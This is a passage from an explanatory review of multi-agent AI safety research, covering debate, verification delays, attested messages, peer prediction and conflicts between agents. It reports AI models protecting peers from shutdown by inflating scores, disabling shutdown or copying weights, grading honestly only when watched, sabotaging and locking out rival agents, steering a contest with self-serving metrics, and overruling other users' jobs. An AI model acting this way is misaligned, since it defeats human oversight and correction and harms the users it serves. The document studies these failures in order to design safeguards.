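A group can look resistant to a false passage just because most of its members haven't read it. If an agent is right 80 per cent of the time without the passage and 20 per cent with it, a majority vote among two agents who haven't read it and one who has is right about 70 per cent of the time, even if they never talk. Becker and colleagues therefore compared each debate with a vote among three separate answers, with the same number of agents reading the passage as in the debate.

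When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the separate vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. When two or three agents were misinformed, debate beat the separate vote by up to 24 points, though one of the three models gained less consistently. But groups in which all three agents were misinformed still did much worse than a single agent that wasn't.

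The misinformed agent had more influence than other agents because it disagreed with its peers more often and because of when it spoke. It was no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed with its peers. Agents spoke in a fixed order. When the misinformed agent spoke last, a peer that disagreed with it adopted its answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases, compared with at most 17 per cent when it spoke first. A designer can change the speaking order more easily than a model's persuasiveness.

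A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had read the false passage, and didn't significantly lower it when the passage was true. The warning worked better than Basta and colleagues' instruction to demand evidence before changing an answer, which also made some models reject valid corrections. This may be because Becker's agents could compare the passage with what they already knew, which a receiver can't do when the sender's evidence is private.

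The debates used passages that two other models had judged misleading. On two of the three types of question, the other passages did only a third to a seventh as much harm to a single agent.

The researchers also tried a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2 and 25 per cent of the final answers but never improved accuracy, and in two cases reduced it by seven or eight points. The agents had already committed to answers before they received the list.

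### Corrections that arrive too late

A late correction can also make an error worse, at least in theory. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models a group whose verifier reacts to what the agents believed several rounds earlier. Leaving out the agents' influence on each other, the model is

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − βeₜ₋δ

Here eₜ is the group's error after round *t*, β is the strength of the correction, and δ is the delay in rounds. Suppose a group has been overestimating attendance at an event by 16 people for some time.

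| Strength, β | Delay, δ | What happens to the error of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | It falls to 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on |
| 0.5 | 5 rounds | It falls to −36, rises to 74 and keeps growing |
| 0.25 | 5 rounds | It falls to −14, rises to about 12 and slowly dies away |

In the second row, the verifier subtracts 8 in each of the first two rounds, which brings the error to zero. But it is still reacting to the old error of 16, so it subtracts another 8 in each of the next four rounds, which brings the group's error to −32. When it reacts to the underestimate, it overshoots in the other direction by even more.

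The error dies away only if

β < 2 sin(π / (4δ + 2))

The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.618 with two rounds and about 0.285 with five. A slow verifier therefore has to correct more gently. In the full model, where agents also move towards their neighbours' beliefs, links to agents that hold verified evidence can raise the limit.

Itkin tested the idea on six language models with eight numerical questions. A program calculated the corrections, and the agents had instructions to follow them. With a strength of 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, the estimates landed on both sides of the truth in 58 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Without a delay, this happened in at most 4 per cent. The experiment shows that agents will pass on swings that a program creates, but it doesn't show that ordinary fact-checking creates such swings. A separate test used 400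 factual questions and a language model as verifier. It didn't establish whether the delay made errors more or less variable, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

The model also suits quantities better than facts such as whether a contact list exists, where it is unclear what overshooting would mean. Still, it gives designers a reason to check a claim before other agents rely on it, and to be wary of making a slow verifier more forceful.

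### Stopping an agent before it acts

One way to avoid the delay is to monitor an agent while it is choosing what to do. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested this in a detective game. Agents with different information had to identify one suspect in a line-up. Any agent with the power to accuse could end the game at any time, even if it was unsure, so one confused agent could make the whole group lose.

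The monitor reads the probabilities behind the agent's choice. One of its measures is entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. If an agent gives each of four suspects a 25 per cent chance, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one suspect 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A small classifier, trained on earlier games, uses such measures to estimate the group's chance of winning. If the estimate is too low, the system restarts the game.

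With up to two restarts, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B won 4 to 11 percentage points more games in the main tests. In a game about sharing a fish stock, where catches could not be undone, the system restarted only the latest discussion. The largest gain in that game was 20 per cent.

These models are old. The method also needs access to output probabilities and training examples of both success and failure. It relies on signs of uncertainty, which an agent may not show when it repeats a false note from its own memory. A restart is useful only before an agent has done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

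### Why a sender's signature is not enough

A monitor estimates how likely an agent is to go wrong, but it gives the receiver no evidence for what the agent reports. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol in which the sender attaches that evidence to the message.

In Ghosh's example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A claims that a person called Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, that the refund software passed its tests, and that A fetched the order from the right server. B has no evidence for these claims other than A's statement.

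A digital signature would let B confirm that A sent the message and that nobody had altered it on the way. It would not show whether A's claims are true, which B also needs to know. A could put a valid signature on a false claim after reading a web page containing hidden instructions from an attacker, or after mistaking a failed tool call for a successful one.

Proof-Carrying Messages therefore doesn't give agents signing keys. A separate service, called the attesting signer, holds the keys and keeps a log of the agent's tool calls. The agent can't change the log, and the service can run on another machine. A signed record made by a service the agent doesn't control is called an attestation.

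### The refund, step by step

1. A asks for permission to refund up to $200 on order 81 within the next hour. The signer records the request and asks Alice. When she approves, the signer records her answer and issues a grant, a signed permission with exactly those terms.
2. A writes its message to B, asking for the $120 refund and claiming that Alice approved. It attaches the grant and three records from the log: the signer's decision to consult a person, the question it sent to Alice, and her answer.
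3. The signer checks that the message names A as its sender, adds the time and a number that it will use only once, and signs the whole message. It doesn't check whether the claims are true.
4. B's verifier, an ordinary program, checks the signature with a key that B already trusts. It also checks that the message is for B, that B hasn't received it before, and that $120 on order 81 is within the terms of the grant.
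5. The verifier checks that the three records are in the log and support the claim about Alice. It then marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed.

B can do the last step without a copy of the log. The signer hashes every record, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains, which it signs. To prove that a record belongs to the log, A supplies the other hashes needed to recompute the final one. The log in the example has nine records, and each proof needs four hashes. With a million records, each proof would need 20. If A changed one character of a record, the recomputed hash would no longer match the signed one.

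A claim is "unproven" if its evidence is missing or inconclusive, and "failed" if it is malformed or its evidence doesn't support it. If A adds that the tests passed but attaches no record, B's verifier accepts the message with a warning, and B should treat the test result as an unverified claim from A. If A asks for $500, the verifier rejects the request because the grant allows only $200.

A grant can also allow A to pass its permission on to another agent. The new grant may keep or tighten the limits but can't loosen them, so a chain of agents can't turn permission for $200 into permission for $2,000.

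### Self-reported success and misleading names

A tamper-proof log can still contain a false report. If A runs the tests itself and reports that they passed, the log will accurately record a claim that nobody has checked. The signer therefore labels each result according to which program delivered it, so A can't relabel its own result. The verifier never treats a result from A's own process as proof. To prove that the tests passed, a separate program called an executor has to run them and report directly to the signer.

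Even with an independent executor, A can mislead by choosing the command. For example, "pytest || true" runs tests and then reports success even if they fail. The verifier therefore accepts a claim about tests only if the command is a single, plainly written one that starts with a test program from a fixed list.

Agents also choose the names of their tool calls, so A could label a harmless request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then cite her approval as permission for the refund. An early draft of the protocol would have accepted this. The current version requires the three linked records, which show what Alice approved. The sender can also ask the verifier to confirm that the approval covers the present request, and B can insist on this. Without that check, A could cite Alice's approval of a $5 refund when asking for $50.

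### How many lies got through

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages based on real tool calls, test runs and approvals. Of these, 712 were lies of 16 kinds, including invented events, altered records, repeated messages and expired permissions. For comparison, Ghosh modelled what other protocols would let a receiver check, working from their specifications rather than running their software. These included AP2, a standard for authorising payments; SCITT, which provides receipts showing that a record is in a log; and RFC 9421, a standard for signing web messages.

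| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond an ordinary A2A message | 712 |
| The attesting signer's signature, but no claims | 643 |
| AP2 | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

Of the other 702 lies, the verifier rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. It marked all 72 claims that rested only on an agent's own report as unproven. Combining the older protocols left a gap because none had a rule linking a claim, such as one about a test, to a record made by someone other than the sender.

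All ten accepted lies relied on genuine but outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a test pass from before a code change that made the tests fail. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that an agent had since overwritten.

Ghosh set four targets before the test, and the protocol missed two. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99 per cent of honest claims that had independent evidence, but the protocol proved 76 of 78. In the two claims it failed to prove, the agent had reached the server, as it claimed, but the server replied "page not found" and the log recorded the call as a failure.

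Ghosh designed the protocol, the lies and the test, and used an earlier round to improve the protocol. In that round, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies, and Ghosh then fixed the flaws that 13 of them exposed. The final acceptance rate of 1.4 per cent therefore applies to known kinds of lies, and attackers who look for new kinds may succeed more often.

A message with one proven claim takes up 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times as much as the same request without evidence. Checking it takes about a millisecond, and the sender waits about a second for the signer to publish an up-to-date hash of the log. The setup is probably the greater burden, because every tool call that needs proof must go through an executor or another trusted observer. Everyone also has to trust the signer. Anyone who stole its key could forge messages, permissions and records.

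### What a record cannot show

The protocol can prove four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a person approved something, that an agent reached a server, and that it wrote a file. All four concern past events, which is why old evidence caused the ten errors. A receiver can refuse evidence older than a certain age. Ghosh also proposes attaching every record from the claimed event up to the moment of sending, which would expose a later test failure but add about a kilobyte per record.

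Proof that an event happened may not show whether it was useful. A test command can succeed without running the tests that matter. In the AI Village, an attestation could have proved that Sonnet wrote the file named after the 93-person list. Anyone who compared its hash with that of an empty file would have discovered that the file was empty. But if it had contained 93 names, the record alone wouldn't have shown whether they belonged to real people.

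The sender also chooses which records to attach, so the analyst could support its figure of 12 per cent growth with genuine records and still leave out the bulk order.

Evidence also has to affect what the receiver does. Opus had Heifer's rejection in its memory but still told people that Heifer was using the tool. During the saboteur hunt, Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having admitted it. Kozobarich reports that other agents began to doubt the evidence even after one of them had produced the logs. Ghosh suggests running the verifier before the model reads a message, so that a program can discard rejected messages and label each remaining claim as proven or as the sender's word.

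Judgements are harder to attest, because no single event makes them true. A log could show that the analyst read a set of sales figures and applied a seasonal adjustment, but not that the adjustment was sound. If the analyst forecasts next quarter's sales, the log can record the forecast and when it was made, so that others can compare it with the result, but a receiver that has to order stock today can't wait for that comparison.

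## Rewarding honest reports without an answer key

A signed log can't prove some judgements, such as whether a seasonal adjustment is sound. For these, a system could ask several agents and reward each one based on how its report compares with the others'. This method, called peer prediction, works without knowing the right answer. Economists designed it for people who review products, papers and grant proposals, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to language models.

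### Turning a report into a forecast

The obvious reward, a point for agreeing with a peer, can punish honesty. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, consider a buyer who has a bad experience with an online seller of excellent reputation. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if agreement earns the reward, she will hide her complaint. Their method instead rewards a report for what it predicts:

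1. A reviewer reports what it observed, such as "good" or "bad".
2. A program converts this into a forecast, which is the probability that another reviewer will report "good".
3. When the other reviewer's report arrives, the program scores the forecast. The logarithmic rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual report, which is log loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

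Suppose two agents review analyses, half of which are good. Each agent judges correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. An agent that finds an analysis good should expect the other to agree with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the agent honestly reports "good", the program forecasts a second "good" with probability 0.68, and the agent's average score is

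0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 ≈ −0.63

If it falsely reports "bad", the program gives a second "good" a probability of only 0.32, and the average falls to

0.68 ln 0.32 + 0.32 ln 0.68 ≈ −0.90

An agent therefore does best by reporting honestly, as long as the other agent is honest too. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

Giving a point for agreement would also have worked here, because each agent expects its own view to be the more common one. This method fails when one report is common whatever the truth. In an example from Miller and colleagues, high-quality products please 85 per cent of buyers, low-quality ones please 45 per cent, and the two kinds are equally common. A displeased buyer still estimates a 54 per cent chance that the next buyer will be pleased, so a point for agreement would lead her to claim falsely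 that she was pleased. Under the logarithmic rule, she scores −0.69 on average for an honest report and −0.75 for a false one.

The reviewers don't have to calculate anything, but the program needs the proportion of analyses that are good and the reviewers' accuracy. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past ratings. A designer can also multiply every score by the same number. Honesty remains the best choice, and a large enough number makes careful work worth the effort.

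### When every agent gives the same empty report

The two agents could also agree to report "good" every time without reading anything. The program forecasts a second "good" with probability 0.68, and the other agent always reports "good", so each agent earns ln 0.68, or about −0.39, which is more than the −0.63 they earn by being honest. An agent that broke the agreement by reporting "bad" would earn −1.14, so this is an equilibrium too.

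Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, dealt with this problem by scoring agents across several tasks. An agent earns a point for agreeing with a peer on a task, minus the agreement that their habits on other tasks would produce by chance. If one agent reports "good" on a share *a* of tasks and the other on a share *b*, their chance agreement is

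ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

With the same two reviewers as before, this gives:

| What the two agents do | Agreement on the same task | Agreement by chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always report "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both guess at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other reports the opposite of what it sees | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
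| Both report the opposite of what they see | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

Empty agreement now earns nothing. But two agents that both swap "good" and "bad" earn as much as two honest ones, because the score depends on whether their reports carry the same information, not on what the words mean. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if there is any chance that a trusted agent with better-than-even accuracy will report honestly on each task, careful and honest work is essentially the only equilibrium. The program doesn't need to identify the trusted agent.

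Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) offers a stronger guarantee, that honesty is a best choice whatever the other agents do. For yes-or-no judgements, four tasks are enough. The program splits the tasks into two batches and counts, for each batch, how often two agents gave each combination of reports. It then calculates the determinant of the counts, which is

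(both "good" × both "bad") − (only the first "good" × only the second "good")

and multiplies the results for the two batches. Suppose each batch has four tasks, and in each batch the agents both report "good" twice and both report "bad" twice. Each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, and the payment is 16. If they report "good" on everything, each determinant is 4 × 0 − 0 × 0, so they earn nothing. If only one agent is honest and the other always reports "good", they also earn nothing, so in that case honesty is merely no worse than the alternatives.

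### A small model that keeps score

Counting "good" and "bad" doesn't work for answers that run to several paragraphs. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model, which they call the expert, to make the forecasts. The expert calculates how probable one agent's answer is, first on its own and then after reading a second agent's answer. The second agent, called the source, earns

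log P(other answer | source's answer) − log P(other answer)

averaged over the agents in the group. A source that solves a tricky problem can help the expert predict even the wrong answers, because its solution shows where others are likely to slip.

Subtracting the expert's initial forecast should stop empty reports from earning anything, but only if the expert has learned how the agents report. Suppose our two reviewers always report "good". An expert that has learned this will predict "good" before reading anything, so the source earns zero. An expert that still treats the reports as honest will raise its forecast from 0.5 to 0.68, and the source earns 0.31, compared with an average of 0.07 for honest reports. The equilibrium proof assumes that experts forecast accurately. Qiu and colleagues propose a reward for accurate forecasts, but didn't use it in their experiments.

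In the main training test, the researchers first damaged a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected fresh answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and had an expert model with only 135 million parameters score them. Using 120,000 pairs of these answers, they trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct grades from a seven-billion-parameter model. The questions covered 85 subject areas, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the result.

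The method also ranked models that had never trained on its scores. Direct graders did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size, while peer prediction worked even when the deceiver was more than 100 times the size of the expert. The researchers suggest that a strong expert can predict the other answers with little help from the source, whereas a weak expert relies on the source's answer, so a misleading one makes its forecasts noticeably worse.

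Scores on individual questions are noisy, however. Across 36 pairings of experts and participants, the honest copy of a model outscored the deceptive copy on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the pairing. Average scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but not in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy (−0.56). When the expert had seven billion parameters, its scores were slightly lower for correct answers than for wrong ones, while a direct grader of the same size did better. Peer prediction therefore looks most useful where no strong judge is available.

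Whether honest agents score higher also depends on how many agents deceive. With four copies of Llama and a seven-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The paper's theorems cover an agent that lies alone, not a group that colludes.

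### Paying judges without retraining them

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies Kong's determinant to three judge models with about seven billion parameters each. A fourth model proposes answers, and each judge gives a probability that an answer is correct. A program calculates each judge's reward over a batch of eight questions and shifts the judge's probabilities in the direction that raises its reward. After ten rounds, the judges vote. The program changes only these probabilities, not the models' weights.

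| Test | Vote before payments | Best single judge before payments | Vote after payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, easy | 84.2% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| School science, hard | 70.7% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| General knowledge | 50.8% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Graduate science | 9.2% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The gains over the original vote are large partly because two weak judges had been outvoting a stronger one. The improvement over the best single judge is between 1.4 and 8 percentage points. The graduate science result remains below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

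On the harder school science questions, the judges' accuracy started at 57, 60 and 83 per cent and finished between 85 and 87 per cent for all of them. The original majority's answers were right only 71 per cent of the time, so the judges hadn't simply adopted those. The rewards seem to have drawn out knowledge that the initial votes didn't reflect, though the study doesn't establish how.

The proof requires the judges' errors to be independent given the correct answer. Chen and colleagues argue that they are, because the judges run separately. But two of the three judges came from DeepSeek, one of them built on a Qwen model, and the third was the Qwen model that also proposed the answers. Models that run separately can still make correlated errors, and the determinant rewards a shared misconception just as it rewards shared knowledge.

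### Reviewers that protect the agent under review

The agents in these experiments had no stake in the outcome of their reports. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study by computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which an honest review would get another model shut down. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, worked as critics at a fictional company. They were not instructed to protect the other model, but all seven did so at significant rates.

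*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes the tasks in more detail. In one, the critic scores 20 of a colleague's answers against a benchmark, and the company will retire the colleague if the total falls below a threshold. The researchers made the answers bad enough to fail. Some critics inflated the scores, and Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right. In other tasks, critics switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the colleague's weights to another server. Some graded accurately only when they thought people were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argued that its colleague deserved an appeal. Critics protected trusted colleagues most, but also protected some that had been uncooperative.

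The replication tested five of the models and found the same pattern in most scenarios, though its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. It also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired. The four models in that test protected the person about as much as the AI, so they may be generally reluctant to harm whomever they are grading rather than loyal to other AIs, but the review is inflated either way. According to Fortune (2026), the original researchers warned that agents may become reluctant to flag failures or recommend shutdowns.

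Miller and colleagues considered reviewers with conflicts of interest and proposed scaling up the scores. In the example with two reviewers, a false report lowers a reviewer's score by 0.27 points on average. If a reviewer values protecting a colleague at one point, multiplying all scores by four makes honesty the better choice. But nobody knows how to express a model's reluctance to shut down a colleague in points. The calculation also assumes that the other reviewer is honest. If both want to protect the colleague, both can report "good", which protects it and gives each of them a score of −0.39 instead of −0.63. Multiplying the scores widens this difference and gives them more reason to lie.

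Subtracting chance agreement solves this if the reviewers inflate everything, but not if they inflate selectively. Suppose half the analyses come from trusted colleagues and half from strangers, and both reviewers approve all the colleagues' work and reject all the strangers'. They agree every time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, so they score 0.50 per task, while honest reviewers score 0.18. The score rewards reviewers for relying on any cue they share, and here they agree more reliably about who wrote an analysis than about its quality.

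Miller and colleagues also mention random selection of reviewers, anonymous reports and excusing reviewers who have a conflict of interest. A designer of AI agents could remove the author's name and keep the consequences of a bad review out of the prompt. That may take some care. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, told Kahn that the models had learned of their relationship with the colleague from documents they came across during the task.

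### Whether a reward changes what a model does

All the equilibrium proofs assume an agent that chooses the report with the highest payoff. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way in an auction. Three agents, each with a private value for an item, submit sealed bids. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

In such an auction, an agent does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Suppose the item is worth 90 to an agent. If it bids 80 and a rival bids 85, it misses the chance to buy the item for 85 and gain 5. If it bids 100 and a rival bids 95, it wins but pays 95, a loss of 5.

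The agent that valued the item most won all 30 auctions with each of two models. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. Anyone who checked only the winners would have missed this difference, and a company that replaced its agent's model could change the agent's bidding without noticing.

The test covers only two models, neither of them recent, and the smaller model's mistakes may not have reduced its payoff. In the example Albayaydh and Zhao give, the rivals value the item at 40 and 65. If they bid about that much, any bid from 75 to 100 wins at the same price. Scout may have achieved its perfect record by repeating the number in its instructions rather than by responding to the incentive. Running the same agents in an auction where winners pay their own bids would help distinguish these explanations, because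 an agent responding to the incentive should then bid below its value.

A score that arrives after a model has answered can't change that answer, and it affects later ones only if the model's weights are updated or the score is carried forward some other way. Qiu and colleagues name two ways rewards can lead models to honesty. One is to train the model on the scores, as they did with Llama. The other is for the model to reason, while answering, about which report will score best. The second way requires the model to know the scoring rule, work out which reports it rewards and act on that. Such a model might also work out that always reporting "good" scores higher under the original rule, and copies of one model could all reach that conclusion without communicating.

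A system can also use the scores without changing the model. It can select the highest-scoring answer, or route future work to the agent with the best record. Chen and colleagues' program similarly adjusts a judge's probabilities from outside, so the same judge called without the program would give its original probabilities. These uses work even if the model doesn't respond to rewards. But the proofs that honest reporting earns the best score then offer no protection, because no agent is choosing its reports to suit the score. The scores only help if they separate good reports from bad ones among the models as they already are, as they often did in Qiu's tests.

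Routing by score also takes many tasks. Suppose a careful reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, another reviewer guesses, and a system compares each with a different careful peer. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, their average scores differ by 0.18, but the result on any single task is mostly luck. The gap reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after about 58 tasks. A system that reviews thousands of posts a day would reach that number quickly, but one that produces a sales report each quarter would need more than 14 years. Peer prediction also can't score the data agent's figures if no other agent can read the sales database.

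## Three agents with incompatible orders on one server

Votes, referees and peer scores can help find out which agent is right, but they don't help when every agent is doing its own job correctly and the jobs are incompatible. Anthropic set up such a conflict in August 2026. Three copies of one Claude model, each on its own machine, had access to a server with a Python program. One had orders to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and another in TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers carried out 120 runs per model and observed each run for four hours.

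Whichever model they ran on, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work more and more aggressively, and some disguised what they were doing.

### How the conflicts ended

| Outcome | What the agents did | What it meant for the users |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent took away the others' access | At most one user got the requested language |
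| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue | At most one user got the requested language |
| Truce | All three agreed on how to end the conflict | The terms varied, from standing down to choosing one language |
| No settlement | The agents were still in conflict after four hours | Nobody had a version that was safe from the other agents |

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98 per cent) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

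The 98 per cent figure covers all runs that ended in a truce, including some in which a Mythos agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better, and can resort to force more quickly.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers chose the contradictory tasks and gave the agents administrator access to the server, a combination that should be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic based the design on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment, but the experiment only shows what happens after such a conflict starts and doesn't measure how often these conflicts occur.

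### Why no evidence can show who is right

When the data agent and the analyst reported different revenue figures, a complete ledger could have shown which was correct. Here, a complete record would show that one user asked for Rust, another for Go and another for TypeScript, and that each agent followed its instructions. All three agents could describe their orders truthfully, and a referee who checked their code might find no mistakes.

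Measurements don't settle the dispute either, unless somebody with authority has already chosen the criterion. A test might show that the Rust version is fastest, but the user who wanted TypeScript might have had a good reason to accept a slower program, such as a team that knows no Rust.

Evidence can still help the agents work out what kind of dispute they are in. If the three had compared their instructions at the start, they would have seen that none of them was attacking the others.

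### How orders come to look like an attack

Suppose the Go agent installs its version and finds an hour later that a Rust program has replaced it. Either somebody is sabotaging the Go agent, or another agent is following its own orders. The Go agent at first considers these equally likely, and thinks a saboteur is three times as likely as an ordinary colleague to overwrite its work. It restores its version twice, and each time the version is replaced again. If it treats the three incidents as independent evidence, the odds of sabotage rise to 27 to 1 (3³).

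But the Go agent has been overwriting the Rust agent's work too. An ordinary colleague with orders to install Rust would keep reinstalling it, so the later incidents are weak evidence of the Rust agent's motive. Meanwhile, the Rust agent is also concluding that the Go agent is attacking it. Each agent's defence gives the other more reason to suspect an attack, and stronger defences look even more hostile.

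According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents might be trying to do. But recognising a rival as a colleague may not be enough. One Mythos Preview agent noted that removing the others' access could harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless conflict that would leave the server unusable. In that passage, it didn't consider asking the others what they had been told to do.

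In many of the runs that ended well, the agents left each other messages in files or in the notes attached to code changes. They apologised, removed their sabotage, explained the conflicting instructions and asked for a person to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

### A contest that favoured its proposer

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the performance of the three versions and keep the winner. In one, the Rust agent proposed the contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents graciously gave up the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

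The choice of what to measure can bias such a contest even if every measurement is accurate. A contest over how quickly the program compiles might have favoured Go, and one over how many of the company's developers could maintain it might have favoured TypeScript. An agent that knows how each test is likely to turn out can pick one that favours its preferred language without saying anything false. The Rust agent made no false statement in its proposal, but it left out its reason for preferring those criteria.

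The contest was still better than a lockout because it stopped the sabotage and presumably left a record that a person could review. But two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, just as if the Rust agent had won by force, and no user had agreed to settle the dispute by performance.

The losers' willingness to give way can also be dangerous. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that developers face a difficult balance, because agents that hold on to their tasks too firmly may fight over them, while agents that give them up too readily may follow a group into something no user wanted. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more inclined to defer to other agents, which contributed to its agents' joint cyberattack on the company Hugging Face.

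Anderson also cites a finding by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can resist correction even when each agent accepts it individually. The language contest suggests how this might happen. Each agent might still obey its own user, but a user who told the Go agent to resume work would restart the conflict instead of changing the agreement.

### Permission and authority

Being able to lock other agents out of a server doesn't give an agent the right to decide what runs on it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes an experiment on this difference between ability and authority. In one setting, two agents each have a security incident to resolve before a deadline, and both need the same escalation slot. The software lets either agent lower the severity of the other's incident or remove it from the queue, but each agent's written assignment covers only its own incident.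 A program compares the assignments with a log of every action, so no model has to judge whether an agent overstepped.

We can't answer that question from the results of a shared task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of 4 to 16 users an agent and had them share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. A language model judged whether there was consent. Runs with this interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it, so judging agents only by the total value of completed work would have rewarded them for overruling people they didn't work for.

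In Anthropic's experiment, whoever is responsible for the program has the right to choose its language, perhaps one of the three users or a manager above them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes conflicts between the people an agent serves as partly a governance question about whose interests come first. An orchestrator with real control could enforce the choice of language by allowing only one migration to start. Telling an agent that it is in charge does not give it that control. The commentary on Anthropic's experiments makes this point about the chief executives of the game-building swarms.

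### Negotiating over more than one thing

People can also authorise agents to reach a compromise within set limits. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated power network with diesel generators and batteries. In the hour it examines, a cost agent aimed to run the generators and draw on the batteries, while a resilience agent aimed to save the diesel and charge the batteries in case of an emergency. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and neither had to reveal its exact objective.

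The agents negotiated directly, through a mediator (another language model) or through a fixed procedure carried out by a program. The procedure starts halfway between their opening proposals. In each later round, it takes a weighted average of their new proposals, and an agent's weight is

(distance from its opening proposal to the last compromise) / (distance from its new proposal to the last compromise)

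An agent that moves closer to the compromise therefore gets more influence.

Suppose the cost agent asks for 8 units of diesel power and 3 from the battery, while the resilience agent asks for no diesel power and for 3 units to go into the battery. The halfway compromise is 4 units of diesel and none from the battery. The cost agent then drops its diesel demand to 4 but still asks for 3 from the battery. Its distance from the compromise falls from 5 to 3, so its weight is 5/3. The resilience agent doesn't move and keeps a weight of 1. The new compromise is 2.5 units of diesel and 0.75 from the battery. The resilience agent has saved more fuel, and the cost agent has gained some of the battery power it cares about more.

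This trade is possible because the agents disagree about two things. If they disagreed only about the battery, the compromise would stay at the halfway point as long as each remained on its own side of it, because an agent's extra weight would exactly offset its concession. The agents on Anthropic's server could not even meet halfway, since there is no halfway point between Rust and Go. They might have found a trade if there had been several programs to migrate.

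In 20 trials of each method, the average results were as follows, where 1 is the best an agent could hope for and 0 the worst:

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Halfway between opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

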